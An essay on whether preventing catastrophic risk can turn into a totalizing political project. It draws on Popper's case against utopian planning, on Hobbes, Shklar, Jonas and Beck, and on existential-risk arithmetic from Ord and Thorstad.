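# When the pursuit of security turns into a totalizing project

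## Popper's argument for fighting evils instead of building an ideal society

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher known mainly for his work on scientific method. He spent the Second World War in New Zealand, where he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of liberal democracy. *The Poverty of Historicism*, a shorter work on the methods of social science, came out in a journal in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. In both works, Popper argues that governments should fight particular evils, such as poverty, disease and war, and give up plans for an ideal society, because people who try to carry out such plans end up concentrating power and using violence.

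Popper's advice assumes that trying to remove or prevent an evil is safer than trying to realize a good. The assumption looks sound for hospitals and unemployment insurance. It is less clear that trying to prevent the collapse of civilization is safer than trying to build an ideal society, since people who believe they are holding off the end of the world have about as strong a reason to demand obedience as people who believe they are building paradise.

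In the introduction to *The Open Society*, Popper addressed an early form of this question, the then-common claim that democracy must copy totalitarian methods to fight totalitarianism and so becomes totalitarian itself. He dismissed it as a historical prophecy of a kind that no social science can support. His objection refutes the claim that this outcome is inevitable, but leaves open whether it is likely and under what conditions.

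### Two kinds of social engineering

Popper accepted "social engineering", his term for the deliberate design and reform of institutions, but he opposed the utopian kind, which follows a blueprint for rebuilding a whole society according to an ideal fixed in advance. In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, he set out the reasoning behind this approach, which seems hard to fault. An action is rational only in relation to some end, and politics consists of actions, so a rational politician must first settle the ultimate end, the ideal state, and only then choose the steps towards it. Popper's oldest example was Plato's *Republic*, whose philosopher-rulers treat the city as a canvas and begin by wiping it clean. The political theorist Wout Cornelissen (2014) discusses this passage in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*.

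Piecemeal engineering, Popper's alternative, is reform by limited measures whose results people can check and correct. He described it in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), and much of the lecture's wording returns in chapter 9 of *The Open Society*. The piecemeal engineer may privately hope for a perfect society but works on the greatest and most urgent evils, with plans for single institutions. The examples in chapter 9, which the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander quotes in *We can work it out* (2024), include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. A new tax is a social experiment of this sort. It takes place in ordinary life, so the reformer can learn something about ordinary life from its results, and the damage is small if it goes wrong.

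Popper argued that nobody has the experience with whole societies that engineers have with machines. Defenders of blueprints had compared planning a society to the way mechanical engineers plan entire factories in advance. Popper answered that engineers can do this only because they have already made the mistakes, and that every new machine builds on a great many small improvements to older ones. Even then, he noted, no sensible manufacturer puts a new engine into production from a drawing without building a model first.

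### Six dangers of a blueprint

Popper's objections to blueprints for an ideal society can be divided into six, though they overlap and their order varies between his texts.

1. A blueprint requires rule by a few. Rebuilding a society inconveniences a great many people for a long time, and since they will not all consent, the planners need enough power to go ahead without them. The attempt therefore "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", as Popper's 1940 lecture has it, and probably ends in dictatorship, though perhaps a well-meaning one. *The Poverty of Historicism* adds another route to the same place, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces. No institution fully controls the people inside it, so planners whose scheme is failing start trying to remould the people to fit the scheme, and for that they need more power still.

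2. The rulers stop hearing complaints, and so lose the news of their own errors. Any large reconstruction provokes objections, many of them selfish or short-sighted, and ignoring these becomes part of the planner's job. But a government that silences unreasonable objections silences reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator then has no good way of finding out whether his measures do what he meant them to do.

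3. Nobody knows enough to predict large changes, or to interpret them afterwards. Knowledge of facts comes from experience, and Popper held that planners had too little experience of large-scale engineering to foresee its results. Hindsight helps less than one might expect. When a reform alters one institution, observers can often trace the effects; when twenty institutions change together, they cannot say which change produced which result. The planners end up improvising around surprises, a condition Popper called "unplanned planning".

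4. Force settles what argument cannot. Science can compare means, but it cannot choose between ultimate ends, so rival ideals of society behave like rival religions and each planner has to win over or crush the others. Time makes this worse. London's Elizabeth line, Alexander points out, is 42 kilometres long and opened in 2022, after people first floated the idea in 1919; a new society would take generations. Ideals change over such a span, and if the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead in the wrong direction. Planners can hold the aim constant only through propaganda and the suppression of dissent. In *Utopia and Violence* Popper expected them to stamp out even the memory of competing ideals.

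5. Living people pay for a goal they will never see. The planner sets present misery against the happiness of all later generations, a total that can be as large as the planner likes. Popper refused the calculation: "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Every period is transient, he argued, so a rule that treats the present as a mere means will treat the next period the same way when its turn comes, and the one after that.

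6. The changes are too large to reverse. A parliament can amend an insurance scheme that fails. A rebuilt society is another matter, because powerful interests depend on the new order and the sacrifices people have made for it breed what Popper called a "dangerous dogmatic attachment to a blueprint". Anyone still dissatisfied, and still committed to the method, would have to wipe out the new society and start again.

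Popper's third objection was that we "cannot possess" the knowledge that large-scale planning requires, but the only reason he gave was that we lack experience of it. As Alexander observes, someone could reply that we should go and get the experience. Alexander still thinks Popper was right, because of what happened when people tried. Soviet planners judged success by the quantity of raw materials that factories used, and by 1957 Nikita Khrushchev was complaining that sofas kept getting bigger and that chandeliers had become heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes some ten million deaths to the collectivization of Soviet agriculture, through famine and the killing of peasants who resisted.

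Yet when Popper wrote his two wartime books, he classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The encyclopedia attributes this to his sympathy for the revolution, the wartime alliance and the scarcity of information about what had happened. Those are fair excuses, but the mistake is a problem for anyone who hopes to use his distinction as a warning system, because Popper himself misapplied it to the most important case of his lifetime while it was still going on.

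### Why evils look like safer targets

The case for piecemeal engineering requires a reason to think that campaigns against evils avoid the dangers of blueprints. According to the asymmetry argument, negative aims are politically safer than positive ones because evils differ from ideals in four ways. Popper stated the first three differences himself, though not as a list. The fourth is a reconstruction.

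Popper argued that people agree on evils more readily than on ideals. In 1940 he wrote that those who suffer can judge their own condition, and that others can hardly deny that they would not like to change places with them. He added in *Utopia and Violence* that we know ideals only from our own dreams and those of "our poets and prophets". When people agree, a government has fewer opponents to coerce. Popper claimed that people agree more easily on both evils and their remedies, but the claim is weaker for remedies, because two people who equally deplore unemployment may want opposite policies.

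Poverty, disease and war exist now, and their victims can describe them. A reformer can therefore check whether a remedy helps those victims, and they can complain if it fails. Nobody can test an ideal society this way, because nobody has lived in one.

Reformers can address evils one at a time, changing one institution, watching the effects and adjusting before they change the next. This keeps their mistakes small and lets them see which change caused which effect.

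The fight against an evil has a stopping point at most when the evil is a particular one, such as a single epidemic. Once that evil is gone, so is the case for any special powers the fight required. Popper came near to describing such an end when he spoke of the "elimination" of miseries, and he thought that reducing suffering gives policy a clearer target than increasing happiness, of which people can always want more. But he also called pain, suffering, injustice and their prevention "the eternal problems of public morals", in a line that Cornelissen quotes. The work of preventing epidemics, for example, continues after any one epidemic ends.

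Popper's political argument rests on a moral one, which commentators call negative utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarians aim to maximize happiness and treat pain as negative pleasure on a single scale. Popper denied that such a scale exists. He wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, that there is no comparable call to make a contented person happier, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. He concluded that public policy should deal with misery and leave happiness to private effort. He compared this with science, which in his view advances by eliminating false theories rather than by establishing true ones.

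Taken as a complete ethics, the doctrine has alarming consequences, such as favoring a painless end of the world because it would abolish all suffering. But Popper also insisted, with Kant, that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Cornelissen, following the Popper scholar Jeremy Shearmur, finds a tension between the two commitments. This tension matters for security policy because the first principle alone would let a government sacrifice a few people whenever that spared many more from harm, and only the Kantian principle forbids this.

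Cornelissen also raises a deeper problem. Popper held that facts cannot establish a decision about ends. If so, the decision to fight misery is no better founded than the decision to build an ideal state, and the contrast between rational politics and utopian faith starts to look arbitrary. Popper granted part of this, calling his own commitment to reason an "irrational faith". He defended it by comparing consequences, arguing that people who settle disputes by argument tend to listen to one another, while those who do not tend to end in violence. This defence is respectable, but it makes the case for negative aims depend on how they turn out in practice.

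### How large may a piecemeal reform be?

Critics find it easiest to attack Popper's premise that social problems can be solved separately. Alexander thinks Popper offers a false choice between tackling problems one at a time and attempting what Popper called a "complete reconstruction of our social world". Many problems are connected, so that a remedy for one makes others better or worse. A sensible reformer would consider them together, an approach Alexander calls multifaceted social engineering.

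He explains its advantage using the fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology. Each point on the landscape is a possible combination of policies, and its height shows how well a society with those policies would work. Piecemeal reformers take only steps that lead uphill. They soon reach a summit, but it is usually a minor one (a "local optimum"), and from there every small step leads down. Reaching a higher peak means crossing a valley, by changing several policies together and accepting that things may get worse for a while. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted but didn't try to plan all of it.

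A Popperian can count both the New Deal and the Attlee reforms as piecemeal engineering, since they consisted largely of separate institutions of the kind Popper recommended. Opponents attacked them freely, American courts struck down parts of the New Deal, and British voters removed Attlee in 1951. Popper admitted in *The Poverty of Historicism* that he had set no limit on the scope of piecemeal reform. For him, the difference was that the piecemeal engineer keeps "an open mind as to the scope of the reform", whereas the utopian has decided beforehand that society needs complete reconstruction. In *Utopia and Violence* he even endorsed an international court and police force to suppress aggression between states, a task he had described in his 1940 lecture as "not even a very difficult problem".

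The valley, the period when conditions get worse before they get better, is harder for Popper to accept. A reformer who predicts it has already explained away what would normally be evidence of failure. While conditions are getting worse, a society that will later improve looks much like one that will keep declining. Voters may still take the risk, as they did in the 1930s and 1940s, but they need to agree on a point at which to turn back.

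Popper's reply to the charge about size also creates a problem. Cornelissen notes that without scale as a criterion, the line between piecemeal and utopian engineering depends on the reformer's attitude, which is much harder to observe. A worldwide programme against a single evil is therefore not necessarily utopian, though targeting an evil does not make it safe. What remains of Popper's test is whether people can criticize the programme, dismiss those who run it without bloodshed (his definition of democracy), and undo it.

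According to *The Open Society*, a chapter from UCL's digital press, Popper preferred that such programmes use legal checks on what people may do rather than direct state intervention, because intervention tends to increase the state's power. He also made some allowance for emergencies. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on his 1944 text, he held that democracies defending themselves against attack can take sweeping measures without suppressing public criticism, while governments preparing an attack have to suppress it. This allowance is plausible where citizens can see the enemy, but a government that only expects an enemy, or says it does, can claim the same allowance with much less evidence.

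### Totalizing projects and catastrophic risks

The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf wrote in 1990 that a utopia is by its nature "a total society", a complete alternative to the existing one and therefore closed. It is total whether or not it is attractive. As a working definition, a totalizing project overrides other aims, covers every person and place, shuts out criticism and cannot be undone. A programme may have only some of these features. Income tax, for example, reaches nearly everyone, but taxpayers can denounce it and parliaments can repeal it. The definition applies whether a project seeks a good or resists an evil, so a campaign of prevention can meet it as fully as a plan for an ideal society can.

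Campaigns against catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of a disaster on the scale of civilization, are the most likely to turn into totalizing projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a disaster "civilizational devastation" if it kills at least 15 per cent of humanity or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. An existential catastrophe is worse, because it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

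Popper had disasters on this scale in mind. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, he said that the new weapons might destroy civilization, perhaps within ten years of the war's end. When he reprinted the address, he added a note extending the period to twenty years. He based his case for fighting evils on the fact that people experience them every day. But nobody had experienced the destruction of civilization, and he did not say how his argument would apply to it.

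## Which evil comes first: violent death, cruelty or catastrophe

Popper expected people to agree about evils more readily than about ideals, and they probably do when they only have to list evils. Hardly anyone defends murder, torture or famine. But a government that fights one evil often risks increasing another. A police force with wider powers may prevent more murders but also torture more suspects, so whoever grants the powers has to decide which is worse.

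*Putting Cruelty First* (Shklar, 1982) concludes that people may agree about right and wrong and still "differ enormously" in how they rank the vices. A Catholic friend of the political theorist Judith Shklar had asked her, with some irritation, why liberals had to "bring everything down to cruelty". He thought cruelty a dreadful vice, but traditional Christianity ranks pride as worse because it is the rejection of God and gives rise to all the other sins. The ranking had consequences in court. Judges who put offences against God first had heretics tortured and burned, while Montesquieu, who put cruelty first, advised courts to leave belief and sexual habits alone and protect life and property.

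### Violent death and the absolute sovereign

Thomas Hobbes put violent death first in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in exile in Paris during the English civil wars. Like Popper, he rejected a politics of the highest good, and he said no such good existed. His argument therefore shows how far a politics that aims only to prevent an evil can go.

Chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* describes people living without any common power over them. They are roughly equal in the one respect that matters, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Some attack for gain and some for reputation, but distrust causes most of the harm. Anyone might attack, so the sensible precaution is to strike first and subdue as many others as possible. Even people content with what they have must do this,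 because those who only defend themselves will not last long against those who enjoy conquest.

Hobbes thought that people without a government would be in a war of everyone against everyone. He counted as war any period in which people are disposed to fight, and compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a war nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the product, and Hobbes thought the worst of it was "continual fear, and danger of violent death". He reminded readers who found this too gloomy that they locked their chests at home, even with laws and officers to protect them.

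Fear makes people want peace, but Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that promises alone cannot deliver it. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote, and a person who keeps promises among people who break them becomes their prey. Small alliances don't help, since a few extra men on the other side can defeat them. A large crowd doesn't help either if its members each follow their own judgment, and an alliance for a single war breaks up once the enemy is gone. So everyone must agree with one another to hand over the right of governing themselves to one man or one assembly, and to accept everything this sovereign does as their own act.

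According to Chapter 18, the sovereign cannot break the subjects' agreement, because they made it with each other and not with him. Since they have authorized all his actions in advance, they cannot justly accuse or punish him. And because he is responsible for peace and defence, he has a right to the means and judges what those means are. He may act to prevent discord as well as to respond to it.

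Hobbes counted control of ideas among the sovereign's means of keeping peace. He reasoned that people act on their opinions, so whoever wants to govern their actions must govern their opinions. The sovereign therefore decides which doctrines threaten peace, who may speak to crowds, and who examines books before publication. Hobbes saw no conflict between this control and truth, because he held that a doctrine contrary to peace could not be true.

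Hobbes started with one evil, violent death, and no picture of an ideal society, yet within a few chapters he was defending censorship. He expected readers to object to living under such a power, and he replied that every government has its inconveniences, the worst of which are hardly noticeable beside the miseries of a civil war. That reply can be used to dismiss any complaint about something less bad than civil war, so it deprives the sovereign of the criticism that Popper thought rulers need in order to find their mistakes.

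The fear of violent death also limits the duty to obey. According to chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, subjects may resist anyone who comes to kill them, even after a lawful sentence, and they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. These exceptions let subjects defend their own lives but give them no right to publish a pamphlet or vote the sovereign out.

John Locke wrote the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) mainly against Robert Filmer, a royalist who derived the authority of kings from Adam, but section 93 applies equally well to Hobbes. Defenders of absolute power, Locke wrote, assume people are so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He granted that an absolute ruler protects his subjects from one another, but compared him to a farmer who keeps his working animals from hurting each other because he profits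 from them. Subjects who ask what protects them from the ruler, Locke added, are told that even asking deserves death.

Locke could accept that violent death is a great evil and still deny that an absolute ruler reduces the danger of it. In section 137 he argued that a person is worse off at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 than at the mercy of 100,000 individuals. Hobbes could answer that a ruler wants strong and prosperous subjects and that divided power leads to civil war. Which of them is right depends on how often rulers kill and how often weak governments collapse. The famine and killings of Soviet collectivization support Locke, and the civil wars that follow the fall of governments support Hobbes. People who agree on the worst evil may therefore still disagree about whether an absolute ruler or the lack of one is the greater danger.

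### Cruelty and the case for limited power

Shklar, whose family fled Latvia in 1939, put cruelty first among evils. In her essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), she asked political thinkers to begin from an evil that everyone knows and would avoid if they could, rather than from a highest good. She was most concerned with what soldiers, police and other armed agents of the state do to defenseless people, since no private person commands comparable force. She concluded that citizens need divided powers, independent courts, and associations strong enough to resist officials.

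Hobbes and Shklar both built a politics on fear, but he recommended concentrating power and she recommended dividing it, because they ranked different evils first. Hobbes put violent death first. Anyone can kill, so disarming everyone except the sovereign might reduce the number of killings. Shklar put cruelty first, which she defined in 1982 as something people inflict "on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear". Cruelty therefore requires inequality of power, and Hobbes's remedy creates the greatest inequality possible. Shklar noted that even Machiavelli, who taught rulers to use cruelty, knew that nobody can rule his equals with it.

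Shklar was also suspicious of rulers who excuse atrocities as necessary. She distinguished responding to a danger from appealing to necessity, which she argued usually assumes that a clever ruler can analyse events and then control them. She called this assumption "the utopianism of efficiency". Her essay followed the sixteenth-century writer Montaigne, who thought politics too chaotic for any such plan. A ruler who aims only at safety can therefore still be utopian about means, so blueprints are not limited to people who dream of ideal societies.

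But a state that is too limited to torture people may also be too limited to protect them. When the federal government stopped enforcing the rights of Black citizens in the American South after 1877, it left them to white mobs, whose private violence was no less cruel than a state's. A state this limited may also be unable to protect people from foreign armies. Montaigne, as mayor of Bordeaux, did as little as he could and defended this as the least harmful course. That policy is sensible when a town's own officials are the main danger to it, but poor when an enemy is outside the walls.

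In *On Negative Politics*, an essay on Shklar, the political philosopher Michael Walzer made a related objection. He argued that fear of power is not a theory of power: "We must address the uses of power as well as its dangers". He also doubted that a politics can be purely negative. If people wanted only to stay alive, they would often do best to surrender or hide. When they fight a tyrant instead, they are defending not only their lives but also their families, religions, customs and plans, which differ from one society to the next.

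Shklar had a partial answer. She never asked for a weak state, and in her 1989 essay she accepted that any system of law has to frighten people a little. According to Walzer, in *American Citizenship* (1991) she wanted the United States government to give everyone who needed it a chance to work for a living wage, because Americans who cannot earn lose their independence and standing. A government can do this and still answer to courts. But her principle does not specify how much official force people should accept to prevent a given amount of private cruelty.

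Readers of Judith Shklar who agree that cruelty is the worst evil still disagree about whether to send an army to stop it. Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer and politician, used her liberalism of fear to support military intervention on behalf of human rights. The article *«Shklar made me do it!»* replies that he misunderstood her.

### Catastrophe and the priority of the bad forecast

Unlike Hobbes and Shklar, who had seen at close range the evils they feared, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) feared one that nobody had seen. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he wrote that earlier human inroads into nature were "essentially superficial" and could not upset its balance. Modern technology, however, can alter the conditions of life for all later generations, and its makers cannot predict all its effects.

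Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed a rule for this predicament, which he called the "prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis". When experts disagree about a technology and some foresee an irreversible disaster on the largest scale, decision-makers should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. They should decide as if the disaster were certain, even if it is only possible.

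Jonas gave three main reasons. First, evolution can tolerate mistakes because it works in small steps, but technology's steps are too large for that. Second, technical developments gather momentum, so people are freer to stop them at the beginning than later. Third, individuals may risk their own fortunes, and a statesman may even risk his nation in a war for its survival, but nobody may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole", a phrase that *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes from the book. Jonas thought that the hope of a greater good never justified such risks, because people can live without the highest good but cannot live with the worst evil.

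The rule is clear when one option threatens disaster and the other merely disappoints, but it is much less helpful when both threaten disaster. If one expert expects a new pesticide to ruin the soil and another expects a famine without it, the rule provides no way to choose between the two forecasts. It also leaves unclear whether a permanent tyranny would destroy the "essence" of humanity and so rank alongside extinction.

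Jonas agreed with Popper that evils are easier to recognize than goods. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", a method of discovering what we value by imagining its loss. Popper relied on victims who could describe their suffering and report whether a remedy helped, but Jonas was worried about victims who had not been born. Somebody has to imagine their suffering and persuade the living to fear it, which gives that person considerable influence.

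Jonas expected that preventing ecological disaster would require austerity, doubted that democracies would impose it on themselves, and considered whether a well-intentioned tyranny might do better. In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, the political theorist Nathan Dinneen (2014) examines the most notorious passage, in which Jonas suggests that political science may need "a new Machiavelli" who would teach in strict secrecy. Jonas also mentions the "dangerous game of mass deception", meaning the noble lie of Plato's *Republic*, a myth that persuades citizens to accept their places in the city. These ideas are strange in a book that ends with a critique of utopianism. Popper had attacked Plato as the model of the utopian planner, and fear of disaster led Jonas back to Plato's methods.

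Scholars disagree about how to read the passage. Richard Wolin draws attention to the benign tyranny and complains that the book's political chapters have gone "entirely neglected". Vittorio Hösle admires the same pages as one of the subtlest political texts of the last century. Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory, because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that should come from freedom. Dinneen argues that the remarks on tyranny belong to the heuristics of fear. He reads Jonas as presenting the tyrant as one more grim forecast, to frighten people into changing willingly before someone forces them to.

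This defence has some force, since a man who really wanted to teach deception in secret would hardly have announced it in a book. But it helps only while voluntary change still seems possible. If readers become convinced that persuasion has failed and disaster is near, the priority of the bad forecast gives them little reason to oppose the tyrant.

### Prevention as a political programme

The sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) argued in *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, that rich countries were becoming less preoccupied with distributing wealth and more with distributing hazards such as radiation and toxic chemicals. The older ideal of equality had contained many positive goals, he wrote, but the utopia of the risk society "remains peculiarly negative and defensive". The aim is to prevent the worst, and the dream is "that everyone should be spared from poisoning".

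This sounds like a public that has taken Popper's advice, but the hazards Beck described lack some of the features that made evils look like safe targets. Hungry people know they are hungry, but a mother cannot taste the DDT in her milk and depends on scientists to tell her about it. Those who define the risk gain political power. Reducing such risks also has no obvious end. In the opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), Beck remarks that hunger can be satisfied, while the risks of civilization are "a bottomless barrel of demands".

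Beck's main example was a 1985 report on farming by West Germany's council of environmental experts. The council wanted surveys of the land down to individual plots, binding plans for the type, amount and timing of fertilizer, and environmental surveillance down to single farms. It also proposed to end owners' cultivation of the most important areas. Beck called this "scientific and bureaucratic authoritarianism". He was most disturbed that the demands followed from the logic of preventing hazards, so critics would find it hard to name an alternative that also prevented those hazards.

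From this Beck drew his best-known warning, that the risk society has a tendency towards "a legitimate totalitarianism of hazard prevention", which claims the right to prevent the worst and in doing so creates something even worse. Democracies face a choice between failing to control the hazards and suspending some of their own principles, and he thought finding a way out was an essential task of democratic politics.

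The example is milder than Beck's warning. The council also proposed to compensate farmers, and the European Union has since regulated fertilizer in detail without abolishing democracy. Its Nitrates Directive of 1991 limits how much manure farmers may spread in vulnerable areas and requires periods when they may not spread any. In 2019, German farmers drove thousands of tractors into Berlin to protest against tighter environmental rules. People who can protest like this do not live under a totalizing project, even if officials inspect their fields closely. Beck's warning applies more strongly to hazards that leave no time for protests or lawsuits.

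Beck also wasn't arguing that governments should leave hazards alone. He was at least as angry with the officials and companies who dismissed warnings as alarmism, and he quoted at length from reports on Bhopal, the Indian city where gas from a chemical factory killed some 3,000 people within a week in 1984.

Hobbes, Shklar and Jonas would probably agree that violent death, cruelty and the ruin of the earth are all evils, but they would disagree about a concrete proposal such as a police force. To settle the dispute, a government would have to decide which evil people should risk more of in order to suffer less of another, and that requires a view of what makes a life worth protecting. Popper had hoped to keep such questions out of public policy.

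## What changes when the target is near-zero risk

Popper's reformers can see the evil they are fighting and stop once it is gone. Whether people guarding against a catastrophe can do the same depends on their goal. A cholera hospital relieves an existing evil, so its doctors can count their patients and close the wards when the epidemic ends. A speed limit makes an evil less likely. No driver knows whether the limit saved her life, but enough people crash every year for statisticians to compare deaths before and after it took effect. A more ambitious campaign would make an evil impossible, so that nobody could ever start a nuclear war or release an engineered plague.

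A near-zero target comes close to abolishing the risk, because the probability of a catastrophe has to become very small and stay that way indefinitely. Governments that pursued "zero-COVID" could track their progress by counting infections daily. A government trying to prevent the end of civilization can't measure progress this way, because the number of such catastrophes is zero at the start and remains zero if the government succeeds.

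### Success that resembles a false alarm

Suppose a government spends a century guarding against an engineered plague and none appears. The precautions may have prevented one, the country may have been lucky, or nobody may ever have been able to make one. The historical record could look much the same in all three cases.

A century without a plague is weak evidence that the programme worked. A critic might think it equally likely that the programme has cut the risk to almost nothing or that it has achieved nothing and the risk is still one in six per century. A plague-free century is almost certain in the first case and has a five in six chance in the second, so it should raise the critic's confidence in the programme from 50 per cent to only about 55. It can't help the critic decide whether the programme removed a real threat or there was never a threat, because a quiet century would be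 expected either way.

*The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the political result is that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less they credit the prophet afterwards. One critic had cited 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never came. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, helped prevent that disaster.

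The ozone case also shows that people can sometimes avoid the problem. Scientists could measure the ozone layer itself, so they could tell whether the treaty was working without waiting for cancers to appear. The evidence on other dangers is more ambiguous. Police who intercept more plots than last year may be facing more plotters, or may have become better at finding them.

Voters may therefore abandon an effective protection, or officials may keep an ineffective one. Officials can present a quiet year as proof of success and an alarming one as proof that they need more power. Popper's reformers learn from complaints and failures, but a failure here might leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom remarked in *Existential risks* (2002) that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. His lower threshold, civilizational devastation, would leave survivors who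 could see that the programme had failed, but too late to help the people it had failed to protect.

### How low is low enough?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six, as Axios reported in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Ord did not claim that it holds for every century, but it can help illustrate what happens when a risk persists.

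If the risk in each century is *h*, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At one in six, humanity survives ten centuries about 16 per cent of the time. Much smaller risks also add up:

| Constant risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 83 million | practically none |
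| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 95,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

A 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, requires a constant risk of about 1 in 95,000 per century. A government that cut the risk per century from one in six to one in a thousand would have achieved something extraordinary, but it would still need to cut the risk about 95-fold more to reach that target.

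Nobody could confirm a figure like 1 in 95,000 from experience. Our species has survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been constant at 1 in 670 per century, we would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving that long, so our survival is some evidence that the risk was lower. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 95,000 in the same way would take about 285,000 centuries. Most of our record also predates the technologies that worry Ord. Officials would have to rely on models of events that have never happened, which is close to the ignorance that Popper thought made large-scale planning impossible.

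Ord's own goal is less rigid than a constant near-zero risk. He calls it existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", in a passage that the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity would first bring the risk down and then keep reducing it. If the risk were 1 per cent this century and fell by a tenth in each century after that (0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent), the risks would never add up to more than 10 per cent. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90 per cent. Ord compares this to keeping within a budget of risk that has to last for the whole future.

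He also has reasons to think that continually reducing risk need not take ever more effort. An institution that manages one new danger well may manage the next, and inventors may eventually run out of new dangers to create.

Ord says that zero risk is an impossible target and that trying to reach it may be counter-productive. But he also summed up his aim as making it "impossible to fail", which the forum post describes as an overstatement, and the philosopher William MacAskill spoke in a 2018 interview of reducing extinction risks "down basically to zero". The looser wording matters in practice because an official with a risk budget can reject a costly measure when the remaining risk is acceptable, while an official whose target is zero can't reject it for that reason. Even with a budget, the work never ends, because each generation has to keep its own share of the risk small.

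### When a tiny reduction seems worth any price

The stopping point can also disappear because of how people weigh a safety measure's benefits against its downsides. An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A measure then passes if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, and *C* is the measure's total downside, including its expense and any loss of liberty.

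Suppose that a catastrophe would prevent ten million billion people from ever living, and that those lives count as much as ours. A measure that lowers its probability by one in a hundred million then saves, on average, a hundred million lives. By this arithmetic, a government should adopt the measure unless it is as bad as a hundred million deaths. Some risk will remain afterwards, and the next reduction of one in a hundred million will be worth about as much as the last. Critics who value liberty more highly can assign a greater harm to the measure, but its defenders can reply by assuming a larger future population. Popper had earlier objected to the same reasoning in utopian planners, who weighed the happiness of all later generations against present misery.

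In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad found a flaw in this reasoning that does not depend on caring less about future people. The size of the future at stake depends on the risks that humanity will face later. He begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that.

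Suppose people halve the risk in their own century and leave later risks unchanged. If the risk was 20 per cent, their chance of survival rises by ten percentage points. Surviving the century is worth five centuries (this one and an expected four more), so the gain is worth half a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, their chance of survival rises by only one percentage point, but survival is now worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. In this model, even eliminating the century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but would not outweigh every other consideration.

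A permanent reduction is different because its value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100 per cent. If people cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, the gain is *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the starting risk per century. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth five-ninths of a century, a 90 per cent cut is worth 45 centuries, and a 99 per cent cut is worth 495. The last few percentage points are worth far more than all the earlier ones, whereas most safety measures have diminishing returns, as when a fourth lock on a door adds less than the first. Thorstad says he knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk forever, but someone who believed they had one could use the formula to justify almost anything.

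Those who think the present risk is high can still justify placing an enormous value on reducing it if they accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger will last a few centuries and then fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth about three. Thorstad argues by analogy that a person who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying only this weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faces those odds every day for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

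Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would cut the risk enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. In his model, however, consumption creates the danger, while most people who fear extinction this century fear new technology. Thorstad leaves open that artificial intelligence might end the period of danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity.

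Thorstad's result shows that anyone who demands unlimited sacrifices for the far future must also predict that lasting safety will follow a fairly short emergency. Utopian planners made a similar prediction when they asked people to accept a hard transition to a better society. Even without that prediction, a 20 per cent risk of extinction is intolerable, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for great efforts to prevent it.

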